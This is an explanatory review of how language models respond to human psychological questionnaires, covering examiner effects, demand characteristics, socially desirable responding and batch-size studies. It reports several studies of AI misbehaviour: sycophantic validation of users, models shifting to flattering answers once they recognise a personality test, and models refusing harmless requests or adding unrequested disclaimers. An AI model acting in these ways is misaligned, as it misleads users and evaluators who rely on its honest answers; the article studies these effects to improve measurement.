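# Sycophancy and examiner effects when language models take human psychological tests

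## Psychological tests, examiner effects and sycophancy

A psychological test, or instrument, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with fixed rules for scoring the answers. Psychologists developed these instruments to measure personality, mood and symptoms in people, and researchers and AI companies now give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The scores can depend as much on the examiner as on the questions. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the same seven anxiety questions after different styles of interview. The average score was 13.1 out of 21 with a warm interviewer, which would count as moderate anxiety in a person, and 0.04 with a neutral one.

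Psychologists had similar trouble with human volunteers in the 1950s and 1960s, and most of the vocabulary for it dates from then. Language models pose an additional problem because they tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

### From ratings to a score

Most of the tests that researchers give to models are self-report inventories, in which the test-taker rates statements about itself on a numbered agreement scale (a Likert scale). Many measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. For conscientiousness, "I am always prepared" is forward-keyed and "I leave a mess" is reverse-keyed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer replaces a reverse-keyed rating r with 6 − r and then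 averages the ratings. Someone who rates the first statement 4 and the second 2 scores 4, because the 2 becomes a 4.

A scorer interprets a test score by comparing it with other people's. If adults average 3.5 on the scale with a standard deviation of 0.7 (numbers made up for illustration), a score of 4 is (4 − 3.5) / 0.7 = 0.71 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about three quarters of adults. Researchers similarly compare two groups or testing conditions by dividing the difference between their averages by the standard deviation. They call the result an effect size, d or g.

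Clinical questionnaires tend to use cut-offs. The GAD-7, the anxiety questionnaire in the opening example, has seven items scored from 0 to 3, and the mild, moderate and severe ranges begin at totals of 5, 10 and 15. These cut-offs are meaningful because clinicians have compared people's scores with diagnoses. There is no comparable group of diagnosed chatbots, so Khadangi and colleagues use the human ranges only to describe where a model's answers fall.

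All of this assumes that the test-taker answers honestly, that it knows itself well enough to answer, and that the trait lasts longer than the test. Test designers know that people break these assumptions, so they build in some protection. Reverse-keyed items catch a response bias, the habit of choosing one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. On a five-point scale, a person who agrees with everything (acquiescence, or yea-saying) scores 5 on the forward-keyed item and 6 − 5 = 1 on the reverse-keyed one, which averages to the middle of the scale. A forced-choice format makes the test-taker pick between two statements, ideally equally flattering, so that it cannot claim both.

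None of these devices helps when a question has no sensible answer. Symptom questionnaires ask how often something has bothered you over the past week or two, and a model with no memory of its other conversations has no past week to look back on. Khadangi and colleagues changed such phrases to "over your recent interactions with users", which makes the question answerable in form, though the model's answer may still not be based on anything.

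### How a language model takes a test

The examiner sends the model a prompt containing an item and instructions for answering. The model works from everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. That can include hidden instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation, the other items, and the model's own previous answers. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or number, and the software draws one using those probabilities, so an item answered with a 4 in one conversation may get a 3 in another. A single run of a questionnaire is therefore one draw from a distribution. Khadangi and colleagues ran 25 sessions for each interviewing style.

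An examiner testing a language model can present the items one at a time or all at once, and can clear the conversation after each answer or let it build up. These choices barely arise with a person. If the conversation builds up, the model answers the seventh item with its first six answers in view, so consistency among its answers is weaker evidence of a trait than it looks. Presenting the full questionnaire at once makes test recognition easier. Test recognition means that the model identifies the items as a psychological test, whether or not it mentions this. The examiner can also vary interviewer stance, which is the manner they adopt while asking the same questions.

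When a chatbot answers a questionnaire, the "I" in its answers is mostly a character produced by training. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, and at that stage it can continue a passage in almost anyone's voice. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often based on which answers people prefer. How firmly the model keeps to this character varies by company. In the therapy sessions, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini played the client, while Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined to and said it had no feelings to report.

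### Volunteers who want the experiment to work

In the late 1950s the psychiatrist Martin Orne wanted to know whether hypnosis gives an experimenter more control over people than an ordinary experiment does. He needed a task that unhypnotised volunteers would refuse, but he could not find one. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes giving volunteers some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, and telling them to keep working. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. The team then added cards ordering the volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. They still went on for hours, and explained afterwards that it must have been an endurance test. These were informal trials with three or four people to a group, so they illustrate how readily volunteers comply more than they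 prove it.

Orne concluded that volunteers try to be a "good subject" by working out what the study is for and helping it succeed, often without being aware of doing so. He used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which they infer what the researcher expects to find. These cues include campus gossip, the recruiting notice, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anybody who takes the same test before and after a treatment will guess that the score is supposed to change. The clinical questionnaires, therapy blogs and case studies in a language model's training text may serve much the same purpose as campus gossip.

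Orne's best evidence comes from research on sensory deprivation, in which people are cut off from sights and sounds. He suspected that the alarming preliminaries caused some of the reported symptoms. He sat volunteers for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich, so they experienced almost no sensory deprivation. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. The other group, of ten people, had no button and were told they were controls. Of 14 measures taken before and after, 13 differed between the groups in the direction Orne had predicted, though only six were significant at a lenient 10 per cent threshold. Khadangi and colleagues' protocol included a therapist's promise to keep a chatbot "safe, supported and heard", which seems to be a similar cue to the panic button.

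Orne also warned that the effect can reverse. When the purpose is too obvious, people try so hard to be honest that they may bias their answers the other way. So even if stating the hypothesis outright changes nothing, subtler hints may still influence answers.

Orne did not think anyone could remove demand characteristics, and he proposed ways of estimating them. The researcher can ask participants afterwards what they think the study was about, but Orne noticed a "pact of ignorance" in which neither side wants to find that the participant guessed right, because that would spoil the data. A cleaner method is to describe the procedure to people who never go through it and ask how they would respond. The researcher can also ask some people to pretend, say to act hypnotised, in front of an experimenter who does not know who is pretending. If the pretenders behave like the real subjects, the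 cues alone could have produced the result. These methods suit language models because each new conversation provides a subject that has seen nothing of the experiment.

It is unclear how much of this holds in modern studies of people. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) tested more than 12,000 participants and found that telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites this result and a framework by Olivier Corneille and Peter Lush (2023) that suggests why. In that framework, participants have to notice the hypothesis, be motivated to comply with it, and have some way to do it, so awareness alone need not change behaviour. Orne's students were strongly motivated because they were face to face with a scientist whose work they admired, and someone filling in a survey is probably less so.

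The results from the 12,000 should not reassure us about chatbots. A language model can easily recognise the common questionnaires and what a high or low score looks like, so awareness and strategy are easy for it. Its equivalent of motivation is whatever post-training rewarded, and there is reason to think that post-training rewarded pleasing the user.

### What the examiner expects

While Orne studied the volunteer, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied whether the expectations of the person running the session affect the results. Rosenthal (1963), in an article also called *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, describes the basic set-up. Student experimenters showed volunteers 20 photographs of faces cut from a news magazine, and the volunteers rated each face from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). Rosenthal had picked faces that people normally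 rate as neutral, but he told half the experimenters to expect an average rating of about +5 and the other half to expect −5. All the experimenters read out the same script and were told to add only hello and goodbye.

Across three such experiments, 30 experimenters tested about 375 volunteers. In each one, every experimenter who expected high ratings obtained a higher average than every experimenter who expected low ones, a result known as the experimenter expectancy effect.

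The bias appeared on the first photograph, before an experimenter could have rewarded any answer with a nod, so Rosenthal looked for its source in the greeting and the reading of the instructions. In a follow-up study, some experimenters sat behind screens and others stayed silent. Tone of voice was probably enough to convey the bias, and visible gestures made it much stronger. Hiring assistants who had never heard the hypothesis did not solve the problem, because in a further experiment their bias correlated at 0.67 with that of the experimenter who had trained them. Laboratory rats also learned less well when the students working with them believed the rats came from a dull strain. When told afterwards that the strains were invented, the students found it interesting that the others had been fooled, but said their own rat "was obviously really dull".

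Theodore Barber and others repeated the photograph study and failed to find the effect, but Rosenthal replied that the failed replications, taken together, still pointed to a smaller one. In *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*, Holtz (2021) thinks the dispute faded when Rosenthal moved on to teachers' expectations of their pupils. In 1978, Rosenthal and Rubin pooled 345 studies in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, and a later review by the US National Academies judged the existence of such effects "no longer in serious doubt".

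In *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, Chow (1994) points out that Rosenthal's students never ran an experiment, because an experiment compares two conditions and they collected ratings under only one. The averages in the original study, 4.05 and −0.95, show at most that people who expect different numbers get different numbers from a measurement. Chow then had 20 students run an experiment on 146 participants, comparing ratings of 24 smiling and 24 sad faces. The gap between smiling and sad faces was 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 in the groups that expected +5, 0 and −5, and these gaps did not differ statistically significantly.

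With six or seven experimenters in each group, Chow's study could have detected only a large effect. Chow himself raises the objection that smiling faces leave less room for suggestion than neutral ones. His logical point is a good one for experiments, but a personality test is a measurement with one condition and one score, and by his own account the bias appeared in that kind of measurement.

An examiner who types can't reveal his expectations through his voice or face. Rosenthal suggested automating the procedure for this reason, and a script that sends identical prompts to a model automates it completely. But the wording of the prompts can still bias the results. A researcher who expects to find distress may adapt an item or write an introduction in a way that invites the model to report it, and the script will then repeat that wording in every session.

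### Looking good to everybody

People also adjust their answers to match what society approves of, even with no particular examiner in mind. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. Allen Edwards showed in the 1950s that the more favourably people judge a trait, the more often others claim to have it. An inventory can therefore end up measuring willingness to look good.

Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published a scale for the need for approval in 1960. Its statements describe widely approved conduct that hardly anyone manages, such as always being willing to admit a mistake, so a person who claims many of them is probably not being candid. Earlier scales included psychiatric symptoms, so a low score could mean either frankness or illness, and Crowne and Marlowe wanted to avoid this. Rosenthal gave their scale to his experimenters. Among 35 who had medium anxiety or had not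 been selected for anxiety, the average correlation between need for approval and how strongly they biased their volunteers was 0.74.

In 1984, Delroy Paulhus divided the tendency to give flattering answers about oneself into impression management, which is deliberate and aimed at an audience, and self-deception, which is an overly favourable view of oneself that the person sincerely holds. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can say with confidence what it sincerely believes. An examiner can still observe whether the model's flattering answers change with the audience.

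### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the particular user it is talking to, at the cost of accuracy or consistency. In 2023, Ethan Perez and colleagues and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues were the first to treat it as a bias in its own right, and they linked it to training on human preferences. In this training, people compare two answers to the same question, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they chose. The proposed explanation is that if people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

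Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. They also compared the answers that people preferred with those they rejected for 1,445 advice requests from three public preference datasets. The preferred answers offered emotional validation more often (38 per cent against 33) and were more often indirect (58 against 54). The differences were in the same direction in a random sample of 10,000 answer pairs from a fourth dataset. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

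These gaps are small and show only a correlation in the data. Reversing the mechanism gives better evidence for it. Cheng and colleagues built preference pairs that favoured the less validating answer wherever human advisers had not validated the user, and trained a small Llama model on them. Before training, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did, and afterwards it did so 12 points less often than people. The same method had no effect on framing, so preference training may not be the full explanation.

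The benchmark scores a model against people who answered the same questions:

S = (1/N) × Σ [m(p) − h(p)]

Here N is the number of prompts, m(p) is 1 if the model's answer to prompt p shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and h(p) is the same for the human answer. GPT-4o judges whether each answer shows the behaviour, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83 per cent of the time. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models tested validated the user in 72 per cent of cases and people did so in 22 per cent, which gives S = 0.50. The models avoided direct guidance 84 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for people. These figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

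A model may score high because it is sycophantic, or because its standards are lax and it would reassure anybody who behaved badly. To separate these explanations, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's side. A model with standards, lax or strict, should blame one party and clear the other. On average, the models told both parties they had done nothing wrong in 48 per cent of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 per cent for the smallest Llama.

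The same logic separates sycophancy from socially desirable responding on a questionnaire. A model that denies every unflattering statement to every examiner is following general norms, while one that reports calm or worry depending on which the examiner hopes for or expects is following the user. The warm interviewer obtained an average of 13.1, an unflattering result that socially desirable responding would have lowered. It is harder to tell whether the models were pleasing the therapist or playing the role of a patient.

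Answering habits can also be mistaken for sycophancy. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) used prompts in which a user reports a bet with a friend on a factual question and asks who won. The user was right in half the prompts, and the order of the two claims varied. Each of 100 questions had four versions, each run 50 times, giving 20,000 answers per model. An unbiased model should name the user in 10,000 of them. All four models favoured whichever claim came last, and they sided with the user most when the user's claim was last. Had the user's claim always come last, part of this order effect would have looked like sycophancy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large overcorrected against the user when the friend stood to lose.

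A model that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. Cheng and colleagues found Gemini the least sycophantic of the models they tested and GPT-4o among the worst, while an earlier study of factual questions had found Gemini more sycophantic than GPT-4o. Llama's small and large versions scored about the same on social sycophancy, though the small one had given in on factual questions twice as often. A general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how sycophantic a model will be on a personality inventory, and an examiner has to measure this on the inventory itself.

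## Deciding what the score should show and planning the runs

Researchers use a model's test scores for four purposes, and an answer that makes the score misleading for one purpose can be useful for another. Some want to describe the model's default behaviour, or how it comes across to a user who gives it no special instructions. Some assign the model a persona, such as a shy student, and use the test to check that the model has adopted it. Social scientists use models as stand-ins for human participants, who are slow and expensive to recruit. And some researchers look for signs of inner states, such as distress.

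Suppose a model rates the item "I get nervous easily" 4 out of 5 after a sympathetic examiner has spent ten minutes asking about its worries, but 2 with no prior conversation. If the score is meant to describe default behaviour, the 4 is misleading, because few users begin by asking a chatbot about its worries. If the researcher told the model to play a shy student, the 4 is correct and the 2 means the model failed to stay in character. If the model is standing in for real students, and they also admit to more nerves when the interviewer is sympathetic, its rating should rise from 2 to 4 as theirs does. Neither rating is good evidence of an inner state, because the conversation alone could have produced the 4, and post-training may have taught the model to deny having nerves.

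An examiner can compare a model's default score with its ordinary conversations, a persona's score with the persona's description, and the score of a model standing in for human respondents with real people's answers. There is no agreed comparison for inner states, so using a test to measure them needs the strictest controls and supports the weakest conclusions.

Even a persona check can mislead. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the personality description fixed and changed the model's role and style of speaking, and the Big Five traits that its dialogue conveyed changed too. An examiner should therefore test a persona in the role it will play. A model that answers an inventory in character also may not act in character. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models with personas answered Big Five items about as consistently as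 people do, but their scores barely correlated with their behaviour (about 0.06).

Social scientists disagree about whether models can stand in for people, and Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*. Some teams give a model a person's background and reproduce the answers of the matching group in real surveys. Others find that simulated opinions lean towards certain demographic groups, that personas become caricatures, and that the spread of opinion can be wrong even when the average looks right. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), models with assigned personalities often handled disputes differently from people in matched scenarios, especially in how the conflict developed over the conversation.

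Hazra and colleagues avoid the problem by using the models' reasoning instead of their answers. They run a draft survey on 50 simulated participants and search the reasoning for questions that different participants understood differently. Such a question needs rewriting even if no real person resembles the simulated ones.

### Choosing and rewording the instrument

A famous inventory comes with human norms and decades of research on what its scores mean, but the model was probably trained on its text. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested for this by hiding the key word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and counting how often the model restored it. It also tested whether the model could identify which trait each item measures. An examiner can run both checks before choosing an instrument.

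Items also differ in how obviously one answer looks better than the others. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports that published studies mostly find that models score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. An inventory with obvious best answers will tend to give every assistant this flattering profile, so it is a poor way to tell their defaults apart. It may still be useful for checking whether a model keeps up an unpleasant persona, because the model has to pick the worse-looking answers to stay in character.

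Other items make no sense for software. Zierahn and colleagues give the examples "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around". These items are fine for a persona or a stand-in, since an imaginary student can have belongings. But when the model answers as itself, the examiner has to reword them, write new ones, or accept answers that don't describe anything real.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, reworded two inventories for models. "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", and a boast about saying anything to get one's way became "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal". Models can answer the new items, but the items no longer mean the same thing as the originals. A harsh book reviewer, for example, focuses on negative aspects without being depressed. Human norms don't apply to the new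 wording because no group of people has answered it. Answers to the reworded items also varied about as much between runs as answers to the originals.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 new items about things that models visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The items used "I tend to" instead of "I feel". The answers fell into five groups that reappeared when the data were split in half. But when the same tendencies were tested with both direct statements and short scenarios, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). So even items written for models can measure the format as much as the tendency.

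When the score is meant to describe a persona or a stand-in for human respondents, it seems best to keep the original items, because the score will be compared with people's. When it is meant to describe the model's default behaviour, an examiner who rewords items should also run the original version, so that readers can see how much the rewording changes the score.

### Whether human instruments measure anything in a model

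Some researchers think rewording cannot fix these tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models' answers did not separate into the five traits as people's do, and that models often agreed with both a statement and its reverse. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024) points out that a model will always give some answer. Anyone can average those answers into a psychopathy score, but the score doesn't show that the model has any psychopathy.

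Zierahn and colleagues check whether models have six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait. A trait comes from within the person, lasts over time, holds across situations, differs between individuals and influences behaviour, and the words for it describe the person well. They conclude that models fully meet none of the six. Their strongest evidence is against consistency across situations, since many studies show scores shifting with the prompt. The studies they cite on stability over time and influence on behaviour have mixed results, so those two features are closer to unproven in models than to shown to be absent.

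The same group (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) then compared five candidate inventories in *Personality Without Persons?* and found that only items adapted for models could reach adequate content validity, meaning that the items suit what the inventory claims to measure. They gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores, so there would be little basis for ranking chatbots by agreeableness. Four of the five traits, which are largely separate in people, also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. A single tendency to give the approved answer could produce this pattern, and the group found that post-training moved scores towards socially desirable traits.

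Defenders of testing reply that a score can describe how a model responds without implying anything about an inner life. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field. They use "personality" to mean systematic patterns in a model's answers, which matter because people talk to these systems all day. They also accept much of the criticism, comparing the use of human inventories on models to giving one culture's test to another without checking that the concepts carry over.

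The reply works, but it limits what an examiner can report. They can say that a model rated the worry items 3.4 on average under stated conditions. They cannot say that the model is anxious, or use the human cut-offs, because, as Ye and colleagues note, nobody has settled what population a model's score should be compared with. A response tendency also has to reappear under other wordings before the examiner gives it a name.

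The objection weakens experiments on the examiner less than it weakens personality profiles. In Khadangi and colleagues' study, GAD-7 scores jumped when the interviewer was warm, which shows that the interview affected the answers, whether or not the questionnaire measures anything like anxiety in a chatbot.

### One respondent or many

Thirty runs of one model are not equivalent to testing thirty people, and Ye and colleagues describe three ways to treat them. The examiner can treat the model under default settings as a single respondent, but measuring reliability across respondents then requires testing many models. The examiner can instead assign the model many personas and treat it as a population, which suits studies that use models as stand-ins for people. The examiner can also keep one respondent and vary the prompts around the same items, which shows how far the answers depend on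 the prompt. This last plan is best for studying default behaviour.

Contreras gave each item to 25 models 30 times. In his main analysis he used 15 runs per model and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once and the sample size stayed at 25. If he had counted all 30 runs as separate respondents, his sample size would have been 750, and his standard errors would have shrunk by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30) even though he had tested no more models.

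### Why a thousand repeats may not help

Repeats reduce the noise from random sampling, but they do nothing about the accident of having chosen one wording over another. Suppose the examiner wants a model's average answer to an item across all reasonable wordings. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, is

SE = √(B²/k + W²/(k × n))

Here B is the standard deviation between wordings, W is the standard deviation between runs of the same wording, k is the number of wordings and n is the number of runs of each. The values B = 0.3 and W = 0.5 on a five-point scale are illustrative, though Tosato and colleagues found that answers to the same question varied by more than 0.3 even in models with over 400 billion parameters.

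| Plan | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 20 wordings, 1 run each | 20 | 0.13 |
| 20 wordings, 50 runs each | 1,000 | 0.07 |

Twenty runs with different wordings give a more precise estimate than a thousand runs with one. An examiner who ran only one wording would not notice the problem and would report a standard error of 0.5/√1,000 = 0.016, which is about 19 times too small. A single wording is enough only when the conclusion concerns that wording alone, for instance when a clinic will always use the same script.

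The order of the items matters in the same way. Tosato and colleagues tested 250 random orders and 100 paraphrased versions of the questionnaire, mostly at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at 0 a model nearly always gives the same answer to an identical prompt. The variation they found therefore came from the changes to the questionnaire.

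A temperature of 0 also hides how close the choice was. If a model has a 10 per cent probability of answering 2, 20 per cent of answering 3, 50 per cent of answering 4 and 20 per cent of answering 5, it will always answer 4 at temperature 0, but its average at temperature 1 is 3.8. Contreras found that for the seven models whose probabilities were available, computing the average directly gave almost the same scores as 30 runs at temperature 1 (a correlation of 0.999). An examiner with access to the probabilities can therefore skip the repeated runs and test more wordings instead.

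Item order can only matter if the model sees its earlier answers. Contreras avoided the issue by putting each item in a fresh conversation. A running conversation is closer to how a person fills in a questionnaire, so it may suit a model standing in for a person. But Tosato and colleagues found that it made answers much less steady in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, though steadier in the four larger ones. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation between runs, so the examiner should record that setting too.

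### Counting refusals

If a model declines the questions about despair and answers the ones about calm, averaging only its answers will make it look calm. Tosato and colleagues discarded a whole run if a single answer was invalid. This keeps the data clean, but it discards more runs as the questionnaire gets longer. If each of 44 answers has a 1 per cent chance of being invalid, only 0.99⁴⁴ = 64 per cent of runs are kept, and these may be the runs in which the model was most compliant. Contreras set a refusal limit for excluding models before he collected any data, and no model came near it. Examiners should fix their rule in advance and publish the number of refusals for each model, separately from answers that the software failed to read.

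### The portraits study of November 2026

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 instruments in Russian, covering anxiety, depression, personality, aggression and attachment to others. Each model took each instrument three times at every temperature they tested, for a total of 2,013 runs. They found high neuroticism in almost all the models. Personality scores were stable between runs, while depression and anxiety scores varied more.

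The prompt for these psychological portraits began "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire", so they describe models answering as a vague persona, though they look like descriptions of default behaviour. Many models explained afterwards that they had simulated a balanced, hypothetical person. The high neuroticism may therefore reflect how models imagine a person filling in such a form. The team had tried several prompts and kept the one with the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. This is a sensible way to collect complete data, but it probably favours wording that gets models to drop the assistant character.

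Fedorinina and colleagues publish the prompt, the number of repeats, the temperatures and the missing responses for each model. DeepSeek-R1 had 53 missing responses, which they attribute mainly to formatting errors, and the smaller GPT-OSS model had 17, which they attribute to refusals and requests for more information. They varied only the temperature, so their stability figures don't show the effect of changing the wording or order. The model versions are less clear. One model appears as both GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna, and the ten OpenAI models share two access dates, in April and September, with no indication of which model they tested when. They also say that a profile is only shorthand for patterns of answers, which fits poorly with their title.

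The weakest part of the study is its unit of analysis. They asked 15 people to take the same tests as the chatbots they regularly used, and reported a correlation of 0.63 between people and chatbots, with a very small p-value, as evidence that models adapt to their users. The calculation treats 15 people times 40 scales as 600 observations. But typical scores differ from scale to scale. If most people and most chatbots score low on depression and high on openness, any person's profile will correlate with any chatbot's. The correlation was not significant for the anxiety and depression questionnaires taken separately. Comparing each person with somebody else's chatbot would show how much of the 0.63 depends on the user.

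## Checking whether the model recognises the test

An examiner also has to decide how many items to put in each prompt. GPT-4's scores moved by more than one human standard deviation when the number of items per prompt rose from one to twenty, most likely because twenty items together are easy to recognise as a personality test.

### The batch-size experiment

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) first reported this effect in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, and varied the number of items in each prompt. Each prompt started a new conversation, so a full run took 100 conversations with one item per prompt and five with twenty. The instructions resembled those given to people, with an added request to reply with exactly one number per item. They ran each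 condition 30 times.

When the number of items per prompt rose from one to twenty, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, while its scores for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points. All five scores moved in the direction people generally prefer, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

The team compared models by measuring the change between one and ten items per prompt. They also showed models five random items and asked where the questions came from.

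| Model | Average shift, in points | In human standard deviations | Identified a personality survey from five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | over 90% |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 | over 90% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 | over 90% (given for Claude 3 as a whole) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 45% |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 | not given |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 | over 90% (given for Claude 3 as a whole) |
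| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | not given |

The abstract compares GPT-4's shift of 1.20 with Llama 3's 0.98, but the 1.20 is for twenty items and the 0.98 for ten. With ten items for both, the gap is much smaller, 1.06 against 0.98. Within each company's family, the larger or newer model shifted more. All eight models are now old, so the table is better evidence that the effect exists than of its current size.

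### From scale points to percentiles

Salecha and colleagues divided each change in points by the standard deviation of people's scores on the same trait. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell by 0.85 points, from 2.87 to 2.02. They report this as 1.10 standard deviations, which implies a human standard deviation of about 0.77 points. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average person from the 50th percentile to the 14th. On the other four traits, a rise of 1.22 standard deviations would take an average person to the 89th percentile.

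In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha compared the effect to talking to an average person who, after five questions, is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. That percentile is about right for twenty items per prompt, not five, and only if the model started at the human average.

Using an actual human average avoids that assumption but requires choosing norms. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives a human mean of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 0.88 for neuroticism on a different Big Five inventory. By those norms, GPT-4 went from (2.87 − 3.04) / 0.88 = −0.19 to (2.02 − 3.04) / 0.88 = −1.16, or from about the 42nd percentile to the 12th. The shift shrinks from 1.10 standard deviations to 0.97. This is only a rough check because the inventories differ, but it shows why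 an examiner should publish the raw scores and name the norms.

### Whether recognition causes the shift

The models that recognised the test most easily tended to shift most, but the relationship is loose. Claude 3 identified the survey about twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet Claude 3 Haiku shifted less than GPT-3.5. The correlation is weak evidence because recognition rates are available for only a few models.

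Telling the model what test it is taking gives better evidence. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to even a single item moved in the desirable direction, about as far as when it saw five items at once. Prompt length and neighbouring items can't explain this result, because the prompt was still short and contained no other items.

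The team also tried to make the effect go away:

- Paraphrasing the items by hand left the bias at a similar level. This shows that the model does not need the memorised wording, but a paraphrased personality item still looks like a personality item.
- Shuffling all the items, shuffling them within each trait, or keeping the original order made little difference. Tosato and colleagues found that order changes individual answers, which is compatible, because Salecha and colleagues were looking at the gap between small and large batches.
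- The bias appeared at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.
- Rewriting every item as reverse-keyed cut GPT-4's average shift from 0.81 points to 0.38, while making every item forward-keyed left it at 0.76. Yea-saying therefore can't be the whole cause.

The answers to each scale's items were also highly consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, was above 0.8 for each trait, where 0.7 usually counts as adequate. The usual reliability check therefore does not detect the problem.

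These results show that recognising the test is enough to cause the shift in GPT-4, and plausibly causes it in the other models. They don't show that recognition is the only thing that changes when the batch grows. A sentence naming the Big Five is also a strong cue (a demand characteristic, in Orne's term), and a model may respond differently to being told about the test than to working it out itself.

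Varying the batch size also can't show which score is distorted. GPT-4's one-item neuroticism score of 2.87 may not be the undistorted baseline that the word "bias" implies. It is close to 3, the middle of the scale, which a model might also choose if it had no particular answer to give. Post-training usually produces a calm and agreeable assistant character, so the larger batch might be bringing out that character rather than hiding something. Comparing the scores with how the model behaves in ordinary conversations would help decide this.

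The source of the habit is also unknown. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, guessed in the Stanford HAI interview that the models' training text included people answering this way and that training on human feedback had reinforced it. He pointed out that nobody had rewarded a model for looking good on a personality survey. The experiment had no examiner with preferences, so the effect fits socially desirable responding better than sycophancy.

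### Health screening questionnaires

Symptom questionnaires are a harder case than extraversion, because the difference between a flattering answer and a truthful one matters to a clinic. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) repeated the comparison with four health questionnaires: the GAD-7 for anxiety, the PHQ-9 for depression, the AUDIT for alcohol use and the FANTASTIC lifestyle assessment. Higher scores are worse on all but the last. He asked each model to imagine being a random member of the public, and gave it the items either in separate requests or all together. Each model took each questionnaire 100 times in each format.

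| Model | GAD-7, alone → together | PHQ-9 | AUDIT | FANTASTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.8 → 7.7 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 2.5 → 5.2 | 61.6 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 → 7.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 64.4 → 72.6 |
| o1-mini | 14.1 → 8.5 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 60.9 → 72.8 |
| o1 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 59.6 → 70.8 |

In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the answers became significantly healthier when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score went from the severe human range to the mild one. Both exceptions were on the AUDIT, where GPT-4o's score barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. The scores of the two o1 models, which reason before answering, changed less than GPT-4o mini's on the mental health questionnaires and more on the AUDIT. Because the effect varies by model and questionnaire, an examiner can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed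 amount.

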